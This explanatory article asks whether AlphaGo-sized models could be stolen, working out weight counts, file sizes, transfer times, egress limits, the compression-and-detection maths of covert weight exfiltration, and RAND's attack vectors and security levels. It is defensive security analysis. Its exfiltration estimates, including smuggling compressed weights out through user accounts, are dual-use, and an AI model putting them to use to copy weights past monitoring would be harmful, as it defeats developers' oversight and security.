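# Could a trained AI model the size of AlphaGo be stolen or copied?

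## The question asked about AlphaGo in 2016

AlphaGo is a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid of 361 points and try to surround each other's stones. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, built it. *Where does AlphaGo go now?* (Hurley, 2025) dates the start of the project to 2013 and puts the core team at about 12 people at most. In October 2015, the program beat Fan Hui, the European champion. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

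Readers of LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI, followed the Seoul match in a thread titled *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. One of them, turchin, asked how big the program was. Wikipedia listed the hardware of the October 2015 version as 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in a neural network). From that count alone, turchin guessed that AlphaGo took up terabytes, and reasoned that a program of that size was not a computer virus, "so it can't run away". Turchin thought a private researcher probably lacked the machines to run it, though a hacker might use a botnet, which is many computers that one party controls remotely through malware.

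Another commenter, Gwern, replied that the number of machines is a poor guide to the size of the program. AlphaGo evaluates a great many board positions as it plays, and sending each one over a network to another machine would be far too slow, so every machine holds its own copy of the same neural network. Gwern thought the same was true of training, where many machines work on one network in parallel. Gwern estimated the size at between 10 MB and 1 GB, reasoning that anything bigger would not have fitted on a single GPU for training, and offered 500 MB as a reasonable guess without counting the parameters. Compression would at least halve that. The first commenter accepted the correction and concluded that at 500 MB the program "could easily be stolen or run away", and that renting the hardware looked affordable for a dedicated hacker.

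Gwern was right about the machines. Another commenter in the thread recalled Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, saying that AlphaGo also ran on a single computer, and that the distributed version beat the single-computer version about 75% of the time. So the extra hardware made AlphaGo somewhat stronger, but the program could run without it. The following year, DeepMind had a much stronger version that ran on one machine.

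The new conclusion is less secure, because a model being stolen is different from a model running away. A small file removes one obstacle to both. That obstacle may well be the main one for theft, but it was never the main one for running away.

One forum commenter described a reporter at a press conference who asked how many versions of AlphaGo there were and how long it took to "clone" it, which confused the DeepMind staff on stage. A Korean-speaking friend of the commenter suggested that the translation was at fault. The friend thought the reporter may have meant to ask about the program's size or how easily someone could reproduce it, which are different questions with different answers.

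### What there was to take

A neural network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that go into that arithmetic. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, over millions of examples, until the outputs come close to the right ones. The weights are stored on disk as an ordinary file. The trained model consists of the weights and the code that runs them.

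The AlphaGo that played in 2015 and 2016 had two such networks. The policy network takes a board position and gives each possible move a probability. The value network takes a position and estimates who will win from there. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human players' moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the online Go server KGS, according to University of Alberta lecture notes. It then improved that network by having the program play against itself and making the winning side's moves more likely. DeepMind trained the value network to predict the winners of games that the policy network played against itself.

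One reader of the LessWrong thread asked whether AlphaGo looks up similar situations in its archive of past games while it plays. It does not. What it learned from those games is stored in its weights, so a thief would not need the archive.

The networks do not play alone. A tree search looks ahead through possible moves and uses the networks to judge the positions it reaches. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out the procedure for the 2017 version, and the earlier versions worked along similar lines. The search runs many simulations, each of which starts from the current board and goes down the tree one move at a time. At each step it picks the move with the highest value of

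Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions searched below that move, P is the probability the network gives the move, and N is the number of times earlier simulations have tried it. At the start N is zero, and the search mostly tries moves with a high P. As N grows, the bonus U shrinks and the choice depends mostly on Q. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search updates the averages along the path that led there. During training, the 2017 version ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and then chose its move according to how often the simulations had visited each one.

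At one point in the second game in Seoul, the two parts pointed to different moves. Hurley recounts that AlphaGo estimated only 1 in 10,000 human players would have chosen its 37th move. A policy network trained on human games would presumably have given that move a very low P, but AlphaGo played it, and it helped decide the game.

Silver and colleagues measured how much the search adds to the network's playing strength. On the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the full 2017 program reached 5,185. Its network alone, playing the move with the highest probability without looking ahead, reached 3,055, slightly below the version that beat Fan Hui. A thief with the weights but no search program would therefore have a far weaker player than the one DeepMind showed the public. This offers limited protection, however, because their paper also describes the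 search.

AlphaGo's networks output only move probabilities and an estimate of the chance of winning, so they could not open a connection to another computer or copy a file to it. In Seoul, Aja Huang of DeepMind even had to place AlphaGo's stones on the board by hand. If a copy ever left the company's machines, a person or other software moved it.

"AlphaGo" is also the name of several programs, three of which matter for the question of copying. AlphaGo Fan beat Fan Hui, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, started from random play and learned without human games. The figures in the table come from Silver and colleagues, who ran a tournament between the programs at five seconds per move.

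| Version | Networks | Training | Hardware in the tournament | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | separate policy and value networks | human games, then self-play | 176 GPUs, over many machines | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | separate policy and value networks | human games, then self-play | 48 TPUs, over many machines | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero | one network for both jobs | self-play only | 4 TPUs, in one machine | 5,185 |

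TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. AlphaGo Zero also dropped the rollouts that earlier versions used to help evaluate a position, which were quick simulated games played to the end. Its first instance overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, whereas AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat the exact version that had played in Seoul by 100 games to none. In the 2016 thread, turchin reasoned from the 176 GPUs used by AlphaGo Fan, the weakest of the three versions, but AlphaGo Zero, the strongest, needed the least hardware to play.

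### What DeepMind released

DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition on 27 May 2017, after a match in China against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. The announcement, *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017), promised the Go community 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, one more academic paper, and a teaching tool that would show the program's analysis of positions. Hassabis and Silver hoped that other developers would "pick up the baton" and use the published advances to build strong programs. They did not offer the code or the weights, and gave no reason for withholding them.

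The American Go Association's *In surprise announcement, AlphaGo retires; DeepMind to release 50 self-play games* (2017) reports that DeepMind had no plan to release AlphaGo itself widely, though Hassabis was more than happy for others to use the research. This article also gives no reason. The only hint of one is weak and second-hand: an anonymous Go forum post, *Maybe the upcoming AlphaGo Teaching Tool is not what it seem*, says DeepMind mentioned complications, but not where it did so or what they were. The post is more useful for its list of what a full release would have contained: the weights, the source code, hundreds of millions of self-play games, and the tools that produced the games and the weights. Its writer complained that the public would get a "measly" 50 games instead.

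The decision is slightly at odds with what Hassabis had reportedly said a year earlier. A commenter in the LessWrong thread who had listened to the closing press conference in Seoul understood him to say that AI development would be largely open-source, so that the technology would serve the many. DeepMind was open about AlphaGo's method but did not release the program.

Later releases fit that pattern. The teaching tool appeared in December 2017 and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind’s champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017), covered the 6,000 most popular opening sequences, with AlphaGo's preferred moves and predicted win rates. Users could read this information but could not run the program. Birchfield's *Deepmind releases AlphaZero code* later pointed players to source code on DeepMind's public pages for a reimplementation of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero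 that also plays chess and shogi. A reimplementation is new code that follows an existing method, not the program that won the matches, and it does not include that program's weights.

Hassabis and Silver mention no theft of AlphaGo, and neither does the American Go Association. This is very weak evidence either way, because a company would be unlikely to report a break-in in a retirement notice.

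### Three meanings of "copied"

There are at least three kinds of copying, and they require different things of the copier, but the LessWrong exchange treats them as one.

The simplest way to copy a trained model is to take the file that holds its weights. Someone who gets AlphaGo's weights has the same network as DeepMind, and with the search code they have the same player. They don't need to understand Go or train anything. They only need access to a machine that holds the weights and a way to get them out. This is the method turchin had in mind, and the size of the file in megabytes matters for it.

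A copier might instead reconstruct the model from its outputs, without the file. In this method, usually called model extraction, the copier sends inputs to the model, records the outputs, and trains another network until its outputs are the same or nearly the same. The copier is limited by the number and choice of inputs. Outsiders had very little to work with in AlphaGo's case. They could study its public games, the 50 games from 2017, and the win rates in the teaching tool, but DeepMind had chosen all of those positions, and the outputs came from the whole program, including search, rather than from the network alone. The tool's six thousand opening sequences are also few compared with the 29.4 million positions used in just the first stage of the policy network's training.

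Someone could also train a new model that plays as well as AlphaGo. Its weights would be unrelated to DeepMind's, and the two programs might well choose different moves in some positions. The new model is effectively a copy if the concern is that strangers get a superhuman Go player, but not if the concern is that DeepMind loses its property. Hassabis and Silver had openly invited people to train such a model. Gwern mentioned this possibility in passing in his reply, saying that one could train something like AlphaGo on a laptop's GPU in about two years.

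Other developers soon built comparable programs, though they needed much more hardware than a laptop. According to Hassabis, by May 2017 Tencent's Fine Art and the Japanese program DeepZenGo had used similar techniques to reach roughly ninth dan, the top professional grade. A year later, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) announced that Facebook's AI laboratory had set out to reproduce AlphaGo Zero's results and was giving away both the code and the trained model, which had beaten world-champion professionals. From then on, anyone who only wanted a Go program of that class could download one legally and had no obvious reason to break into DeepMind for it. A thief would need another motive, such as wanting that particular program or wanting to know exactly how DeepMind had built it.

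## How large the networks are and how fast they can be moved

DeepMind published the layout of AlphaGo's networks, so anyone can work out the number of weights by multiplication. That number implies much smaller files than the 500 MB that Gwern guessed.

### Counting the weights

AlphaGo's networks are convolutional, which means that they treat the board much as an image-recognition program treats a picture. The input is a stack of planes, and each plane is a 19 × 19 grid with one number for every point on the board. A filter is a small window of weights, for example 3 × 3 points across and as deep as the stack. The network slides this window over the board. At each point it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds up the results. Each filter turns the stack into one new plane, and the new planes are the input to the next layer. Because a filter uses the same weights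 at all 361 points, the size of the board does not affect the count. A convolutional layer has

filter width × filter height × input planes × number of filters

weights.

AlphaGo Fan's policy network had about 3.9 million weights. It took 48 input planes and had 192 filters in each of its main layers. The first layer used 5 × 5 filters, so it had 5 × 5 × 48 × 192 = 230,400 weights. Each of the next 11 layers applied 3 × 3 filters to the 192 planes from the layer before, which makes 3 × 3 × 192 × 192 = 331,776 weights per layer and 3,649,536 for all 11. A final layer with a single 1 × 1 filter added 192. The network also had fewer than 3,000 biases, which are small constants added to its sums.

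The value network was almost the same. It had one more input plane, which showed whose turn it was, and this raised its first layer to 235,200 weights. To turn the whole board into one number at the end, it connected all 361 points to 256 intermediate units, which took 361 × 256 = 92,416 weights. In total it had about 4.0 million weights. Software for training neural networks usually stores each weight in 32 bits, or 4 bytes. At that size, the two networks together take up 31 MB, counting a megabyte as a million bytes.

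Less is public about AlphaGo Lee. Silver and colleagues say that its policy and value networks each had 12 convolutional layers of 256 planes. If the rest of the layout was the same as in AlphaGo Fan, each 3 × 3 layer had 589,824 weights and the two networks had 13.7 million between them, or 55 MB. A third more filters gives almost 80% more weights, because the number of weights in a layer is proportional to the number of planes coming in multiplied by the number going out.

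DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero's single network in two sizes, a 20-block version with 22.8 million weights (91 MB) and a 40-block version with 46.4 million (186 MB). Both versions had 17 input planes and 256 filters per layer. The first block is a single convolutional layer with 3 × 3 × 17 × 256 = 39,168 weights. Each of the other 19 or 39 blocks is a residual block with two convolutional layers, which together have 1,179,648 weights. The parts that produce the move probabilities and the estimate of the winner add about 355,000. The smaller network won the match against AlphaGo Lee, and the larger one, which trained for 40 days, earned AlphaGo Zero's tournament rating.

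AlphaGo Fan, at 31 MB, was about a sixteenth of the size Gwern guessed, but within Gwern's wider range of 10 MB to 1 GB. turchin's guess of terabytes was too high by a factor of tens of thousands, though it would have been fair for the training records. In the 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself, and for every position the training system stored the search's probabilities for all 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass). Assuming 4 bytes per probability and 200 moves per game, those records would take up about 8 TB. The run also produced a new version of the network every 1,000 training steps, and all of the roughly 3,100 versions together would fill nearly 600 GB, though a thief who only wanted to play Go would need just one.

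*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), an engineering paper from Google, provides a check on these sums. It describes the TPU chip and lists six neural networks that made up 95% of its work in Google's data centres. Two of them, AlphaGo and the image-recognition network Inception, are convolutional, but the paper does not match the names to the rows of figures. One has 8 million weights and the other has 100 million. The chip performed 2,888 operations per byte of the smaller network's weights while processing 8 inputs at a time. Since 2,888 is 8 × 361, and a Go board has 361 points, the network used each weight once per point for each input, so it is almost certainly AlphaGo.

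It has 8 million weights in 16 layers. This matches neither AlphaGo Fan nor the layout assumed above for AlphaGo Lee, in which the policy network has 6.8 million weights in 13 layers. Google may have been running a somewhat deeper version. Still, the figure confirms that a network from the 2016 AlphaGo had several million weights.

A second comparison is Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's method. Its developers publish the trained networks. The largest, which they enter in competitions between chess programs, is a 380 MB file. A small one with 256 filters and 10 blocks is 30 to 40 MB, and the smallest, meant for games against humans, is 10 MB or less. The comparison is rough because Lc0's current networks have a different internal design from AlphaGo Zero's, but it suggests that files of tens or hundreds of megabytes are normal for programs of this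 kind.

The same list shows why Gwern's estimate from GPU memory was too high. Lc0's 380 MB network needs 4 GB of graphics card memory to run, and the 30 to 40 MB network needs 1.6 GB. Most of that memory holds intermediate results, and training needs even more than playing. The GPU's memory therefore sets only an upper limit on the file size, and the file can be much smaller.

### Fewer bits per weight

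Once training is over, each weight can be stored in fewer than 32 bits through quantisation, which rounds it to one of a smaller set of values. Using 8 bits allows 256 values and shrinks the file to a quarter of its size. AlphaGo Fan's networks would then take up 8 MB, AlphaGo Lee's 14 MB, and AlphaGo Zero's 23 MB or 46 MB.

Rounding loses some accuracy, because it makes every weight slightly wrong. Jouppi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that 8 bits were usually good enough for running a trained network, as opposed to training one. Their measurements suggest that Google rounded AlphaGo's weights to 8 bits. The TPU reaches its top speed of 92 trillion operations per second only when both the weights and the numbers they multiply are 8 bits wide. If either is 16 bits wide, the top speed halves to 46 trillion. The Go network ran at 86 trillion, so the copy in Google's data centres probably had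 one byte per weight, and a thief who found that copy would have had a quarter as much data to move. Jouppi and colleagues do not say how much playing strength AlphaGo lost through the rounding, if any.

The number of bits per weight matters little to someone stealing a program as small as AlphaGo, because 186 MB is already easy to move. With today's much larger language models, it can determine whether a theft takes days or months.

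### What the weights file lacks

The weights are useful only if other software feeds the network the right input. Of AlphaGo Fan's 48 input planes, just three showed where the stones were. Most of the others held facts that a separate program had to compute from the position: how many liberties (empty neighbouring points) each group of stones had, how long ago each stone was played, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a ladder, a long forced chase across the board, would succeed. A thief would have to rebuild that program to match the original. If the planes arrived in a different order than in training, the network would still produce move probabilities, but they would be worthless.

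DeepMind published the list of planes, so rebuilding the encoding is possible but still fiddly. AlphaGo Zero's encoding is much simpler. According to Silver and colleagues, its 17 planes show each player's stones over the last eight positions and whose turn it is. A competent programmer could write that encoding in an afternoon.

AlphaGo Fan also had a third trained part, a very simple model used in its rollouts that scored moves by the pattern of stones around them. This model had about 110,000 weights and took up less than half a megabyte. In DeepMind's tests, the single-machine version of AlphaGo had a rating of 2,890 with rollouts and 2,177 without them. A thief who took the two large networks but missed this small file would have a program rated about 700 points lower, unless the thief trained a replacement from human games, as DeepMind had done.

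A thief would still have to write the search code from DeepMind's description. Its behaviour depends on a few settings, such as how strongly it favours moves that it has rarely tried. Silver and colleagues tuned these automatically, and tuned them again for the larger network. Someone with a stolen copy could do the same by playing versions with different settings against each other. A capable programmer could do all this, so lacking the original code would not make the copy useless.

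### Transfer times

Network speeds are measured in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, which are 8 bits each. A good home connection can reach 100 megabits per second, or 12.5 MB per second. The table gives the transfer time for each version at 4 bytes per weight.

| Networks | Weights | File at 4 bytes per weight | File at 1 byte per weight | Time for the 4-byte file at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
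| AlphaGo Fan, both networks | 7.9 million | 31 MB | 8 MB | 2.5 seconds |
| AlphaGo Lee, both networks (layout partly assumed) | 13.7 million | 55 MB | 14 MB | 4.4 seconds |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | 22.8 million | 91 MB | 23 MB | 7.3 seconds |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 46.4 million | 186 MB | 46 MB | 15 seconds |

Language models are thousands of times larger. Llama-3-70B, whose weights Meta lets anyone download, has 70 billion weights. At 2 bytes each, they total 140 GB and take about three hours to transfer over the same connection. A model with a trillion weights at 1 byte each is a 1 TB file and takes 22 hours.

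Even 22 hours is not long for an intruder on a server that nobody is watching. Data centres also have much faster connections than homes, and at 10 gigabits per second the trillion-weight model could be copied out in 13 minutes. So connection speed protects neither kind of model. A large file helps the defender only if someone would notice that much data leaving, or if the data centre blocks transfers that large.

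### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a server or data centre in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for it in terms of information. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network. The limit is attractive as a last line of defence because the defender does not have to foresee how an intruder will get in or which weakness the intruder will use. It does not stop someone from carrying the data out by hand.

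A 10 GB transfer limit works well against the theft of a trillion-weight model. At one byte per weight, it lets through only 1% of the file, which is of little use to anyone. The same limit would not have stopped a thief from taking AlphaGo's networks, since 10 GB could hold more than fifty copies of AlphaGo Zero's larger network, or more than three hundred copies of AlphaGo Fan's two networks together.

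The effect of the 10 GB limit also depends on whether it is a total or a daily allowance. With a daily allowance, a thief who used all of it without being noticed could take 1 TB in 100 days. A company that serves customers has to keep sending them answers, so its limit must be an allowance of some kind. Such a limit delays the theft, and the defender has to catch the thief in the meantime.

Customers' needs limit how tight the allowance can be. Rinberg and colleagues therefore look for ways to shrink a language model's answers before they leave the protected machines. Their least risky method loses no information and uses a smaller language model at both ends to predict the next piece of text, so only the corrections to its predictions have to be sent. On a collection of real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to 18% of its size with a general-purpose model and to 9% with models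 adapted to the topic. The standard compression program gzip, measured the same way, reduced it only to 77%.

The most extreme method from Rinberg and colleagues sends ten bits. A small model attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt. The large model answers them, and the small model revises its solution. Only the ten answers have to leave the protected machine. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having the most capable model send out only these answers, while a weaker model outside writes the text the customer reads. With this method, the small model solved between 7% and 72%, depending on the test, of the problems that it had first got wrong and the large model could solve.

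The small model could achieve most of that gain without the large model. As a control, Rinberg and colleagues had the small model answer its own questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it then fixed 19% of its errors, compared with 23% when the large model answered. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the figures were 6.5% and 7.9%, and on competition mathematics the small model did slightly better without help. The large model was also given the correct solution, which it would not have in real use. A service that sends only ten bits per answer is therefore still far from one that customers would accept. Lossless compression looks usable now, and it would already allow a much tighter limit on text.

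There is little public evidence about who uses egress limits. The only AI developer that Rinberg and colleagues cite in support of them is Anthropic, where two of the paper's five authors work. The citation, to a 2025 document, gives no figure for the limit and is not evidence of what other companies do.

### Compression and the chance of being caught

The defender plans to limit how fast data can leave, so that the theft takes a long time. The thief can respond by making the file smaller. Two short formulas show how much this helps.

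Let the file have a certain size, and let the thief shrink it by some factor before sending it, so that a factor of 10 means a tenth of the original size. The thief can get a certain amount of data out per day without breaking the limit. The number of days needed is then

T = size ÷ (compression factor × usable outbound rate).

Now suppose that on each day the defender has the same probability p of noticing the theft. The thief gets through one day with probability 1 − p, through two days with (1 − p) × (1 − p), and through all T days with

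success = (1 − p)^T.

Compression appears in the exponent, so it changes the odds of a successful theft most when stealing the uncompressed file would be slow and risky. It barely changes them when the uncompressed file could be stolen in an afternoon.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to a system the size of GPT-4. Its formula for T multiplies by the compression ratio, the compressed size divided by the original size, which the paper sets at 1/32. This is equivalent to dividing by a compression factor of 32 in the formula above. Using 32 as the ratio would make the time about a thousand times too long.

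The estimate assumes a model with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB, and a 0.1% chance per day that the defender notices the theft. The thief has already broken into the server and can read the weights, but cannot physically copy them onto a drive, so the data has to leave in the answers that the service sends to its users. The thief controls at most 200,000 of the 100 million user accounts, and at most a tenth of what those accounts receive can carry stolen data. The amount that can leave therefore depends on what the service produces. The next table shows the thief's best case, in which both limits are reached.

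| What each user receives per day | Usable rate per day | Time uncompressed | Time at 1/32 of the size | Chance of success, uncompressed and compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2% and 83% |
| the same and one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% and 99.6% |
| the same and 30 minutes of speech | 607 GB | 6 days | 4.4 hours | above 99% in both cases |
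| the same and 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes | above 99% in both cases |

The second row corresponds to Brown and colleagues' main claim, that compression cuts the time from months to days. The first row shows the largest change in the odds, from almost certain failure to probable success. In the last two rows, the service sends out so much data that the thief hardly needs compression.

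These thefts are hypothetical, and the inputs are estimates. The daily chance of detection matters most, and Brown and colleagues call their value for it highly situational. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% cuts the compressed theft's chance of success in the first row from 83% to 15%. They also assume that the chance of detection stays the same however much the thief sends, which they acknowledge is a limitation. A thief who used 200,000 accounts at full capacity would presumably be easier to notice than one who used ten. Compressing the AI model on the victim's servers might also attract attention, and their calculation leaves that out.

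The evidence for the compression itself is stronger, at least up to a point. Companies that compress a model to run it cheaply need the compressed version to work straight away, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with more training. Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight language model with 1.5 billion weights. They reduced it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, a factor of about 14, though they round it up to 16. After retraining on roughly 0.01% as much text as the original training had used, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, compared with 56.5% for the original. A network that started from random weights and got the same retraining scored 25.6%, about what guessing would give, so the ability came from the compressed weights.

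This compression also made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary web text, with its error rising from 3.28 to 3.69, so Brown and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as compression without a drop in performance. At 0.58 bits per weight, a factor of about 28, the exam score fell to 48.4%. The theft calculation assumes a factor of 32, slightly beyond the most extreme setting in this test, so the thief in the table would end up with a noticeably weaker model than the one on the server.

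The evidence that larger models compress even better is indirect. When Brown and colleagues compressed Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight, a factor of 160, the compressed weights stayed close to the originals. They lacked the computing resources to fully test what the compressed Llama could do, so the factor of 160 is extrapolated from the error in the weights. Qwen2-7B, the larger of the two models they did test, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on the exam at about 1.5 bits per weight, a much bigger loss than the smaller model's at 1.15. The comparison is not quite fair, because the larger model got only a twentieth as much retraining, but it does not support the claim that larger models compress better.

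If the factor of 160 did hold for a trillion-weight model, the file would shrink to 12.5 GB, just over the 10 GB limit. Compression this strong is the main threat to the case for egress limits. Rinberg and colleagues argue that defenders can set tight limits because text is generally easier to compress than weights, though they acknowledge in a footnote that others are working on compressing weights. As the thief's compression improves, a given limit protects less, and the defender has to compress the outgoing text further to compensate. In the text-only case above, cutting the thief's usable rate tenfold would lower the success rate of the compressed theft from 83% to 15%.

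Brown and colleagues also tried to protect the weights themselves. Extra training that made a model harder to compress raised the cost of compression by only 3–10%. They also tried changing the weights at regular intervals, without changing what the model does, so that a thief could not combine pieces taken at different times, but they found a way around this defense. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. It survived a round of further training without any errors, though they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark cannot prevent theft, but it can help show where a stolen copy came from. It might suit a small network like AlphaGo's better than a limit on traffic does, although they tested it only on a language model.

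### Which sizes a limit protects

The formulas also show how large a model must be before a limit protects it. The thief's chance of success falls to one half when the transfer time, T, reaches about 0.69 ÷ p days. That is 693 days if the daily chance of detection, p, is 0.1%, and 69 days if it is 1%. Multiplying T by the usable rate and the compression factor gives the model size at which the thief's chance is one half.

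The limit on the text-only service lets 0.6 GB leave per day. If the chance of detection is 1% per day, a thief has an even chance of copying out 41 GB uncompressed without being detected. Compression by a factor of 14, as with the small Qwen model, raises that size to about 580 GB, and a factor of 32 raises it to 1.3 TB. The limit therefore protects a model of several terabytes much better than one like Llama-3-70B. At 140 GB, that model would take 233 days to copy uncompressed but only 17 days at a factor of 14. If the service also sends images, speech or video, these sizes rise steeply, and a limit loose enough for the customers no longer protects even the largest models.

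AlphaGo Zero is far below any of these sizes. At 0.6 GB per day, an attacker could move its 186 MB out in seven and a half hours without compression. If the chance of detection were 1% per day, the defender would have to keep the attacker's usable rate under 2.7 MB per day, less data than a single photograph from many cameras, to reduce the odds of a successful theft to one half.

Such a limit would have been quite practical, however, for a machine that only plays Go. A match server that sent out only moves could have protected the weights from theft over the network. Each move is one of 362 options, which takes 9 bits to express, so the 500 moves AlphaGo might send in a five-game match would total less than a kilobyte. Even if a thief could have replaced every bit with stolen data, sending out the larger AlphaGo Zero model, which is 46 MB at one byte per weight, would have taken about 41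 million moves.

A limit like that between the machines that trained AlphaGo Zero would have stopped the training. Silver and colleagues used 64 GPU workers and 19 parameter servers, which had to keep exchanging updates to the weights, and the machines that generated self-play games needed a new copy of the network whenever a better version appeared. DeepMind could therefore have placed a tight limit only around the whole group of machines.

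## Where weights are stored and who can reach them there

A limit on outgoing traffic protects only the machines behind it, and a weights file seldom stays on one group of machines. The training system writes it to disk, researchers copy it for experiments, backup software copies it again, and a server loads it to answer users. Some developers also give it to a hosting company or install it on customers' phones. Different people can reach the file in each place, where it may be encrypted or readable. DeepMind seems never to have described how it stored AlphaGo's weights, but we can still assess how well the usual defences would protect a file the size of AlphaGo Zero's (186 MB, or 46 MB at one byte per weight).

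### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, is perhaps the most detailed public guide to these defences. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the wider security industry and government. It lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of reaching the weights or getting closer to them, in nine categories.

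Four of the nine categories cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing passwords or other credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a forgotten second copy of the weights. The other five are AI-specific attacks (such as reconstructing a model from its answers), eavesdropping and side channels, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing staff. According to RAND, attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 attack methods somewhere, though not necessarily against an AI company.

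RAND also sorts attackers into five levels of capability and defines a matching security level for each. A system at security level 3 (SL3), for example, can probably stop attackers at the third level and below. Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures that protect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | 128-bit encryption, a log of who opened the file |
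| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort | storage on servers only, 256-bit encryption with keys in a separate system, checks for stray copies |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | central storage, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | standard operations by leading state agencies | isolated storage, confidential computing, output limits built into the hardware, four layers |
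| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | storage with no connection to the outside world, eight layers |

In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet reach SL5. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore based on informed opinion, and RAND offers them as a rough guide rather than a standard.

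The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each kind of attacker. Eight of the 38 attacks got the lowest rating for everyone up to criminal syndicates, but a higher one for state agencies. A company that plans only against criminals may therefore have no defence against those eight.

The framework assumes a large model. RAND expects the most advanced models to take up terabytes, which makes their theft "easier to monitor or prevent". AlphaGo Zero's file is less than 1/5,000 of a terabyte, so the assumption fails for it. The assumption is not entirely safe for large models either, since RAND's examples of badly configured systems include a 2023 incident in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data.

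Most of RAND's measures do not depend on size, however. The next table goes through the main ones for a file of 186 MB.

| Protection | How well it works for a 186 MB file |
|---|---|
| Encryption of the stored file | as well as for a 1 TB file |
| Access control, with approval by more than one person | as well as for a 1 TB file |
| Software that runs the model but cannot copy it | as well as for a 1 TB file |
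| Log of every access | records the access, but reading the file takes about a second, so the log mostly helps afterwards |
| Search for stray copies | less well, because a small file is easier to overlook |
| Ban on phones and storage devices near the servers | still useful, but even the smallest memory card is now a risk |
| Alarm or limit on large transfers | hardly at all on a busy network |

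The measures at the top of this table stop a thief from getting a readable copy, while those at the bottom try to catch or slow a thief who already has one. The bottom measures are weaker when the file is small, so the owner of a small model has to rely more on the top ones. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output even for large models. Some called them an incredibly useful tool, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

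### The training cluster and its checkpoints

A network's weights first exist in the memory of the machines that train it. They must be readable there because training changes them at every step. The engineers who run the training can reach them, as can the cluster's administrators and any software running as part of the job.

A small model is more exposed than a large one on the machines that run it, because a single machine can hold all of its weights. As Gwern pointed out in 2016, each machine that evaluates Go positions has its own copy of the network. An intruder who controlled just one of AlphaGo Zero's 64 GPU workers would have had the whole model. A language model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 2 TB, and a server with eight 80 GB GPUs can hold less than a third of that in GPU memory. The developer has to spread the model over several servers, so an intruder on one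 of them gets only part of it.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the training system saves to disk so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. The files of one checkpoint together make up the complete model, whatever its size. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run produced a new version of the network about every 19 minutes. The 77 or so versions from the last day presumably played about as well as the final one, so a defender who guarded only the final file would have left dozens of versions nearly as strong unprotected on the disk.

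Encryption protects checkpoints that nobody is using, but it does not help against malicious code inside the training job, which can read whatever the job can read. This has been a practical concern since at least December 2022, when attackers compromised a software package required by PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. RAND lists the case among its precedents. At SL3, it recommends that code with access to the weights be simple and use as little outside software as possible. That works equally well for small and large models, though it inconveniences researchers, who like to try new software.

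### Backups and researchers' machines

RAND treats additional, less secure copies of the weights as a separate attack vector. A company that guards its main storage well may still have its model stolen from a backup, a test server or a laptop. SL1 relies on employees to keep sensitive data on the company's own devices and cloud accounts. SL2 bans weights from laptops and other local devices, but it still allows researchers to make untracked copies on other servers inside the company if the same rules apply to each copy. The company must either prevent copies that break the rules or search for them regularly. SL3 is the first level to require central storage with strict control over copies.

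A serious breach can start on an employee's own computer. RAND cites the attack on LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. It began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, and a fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

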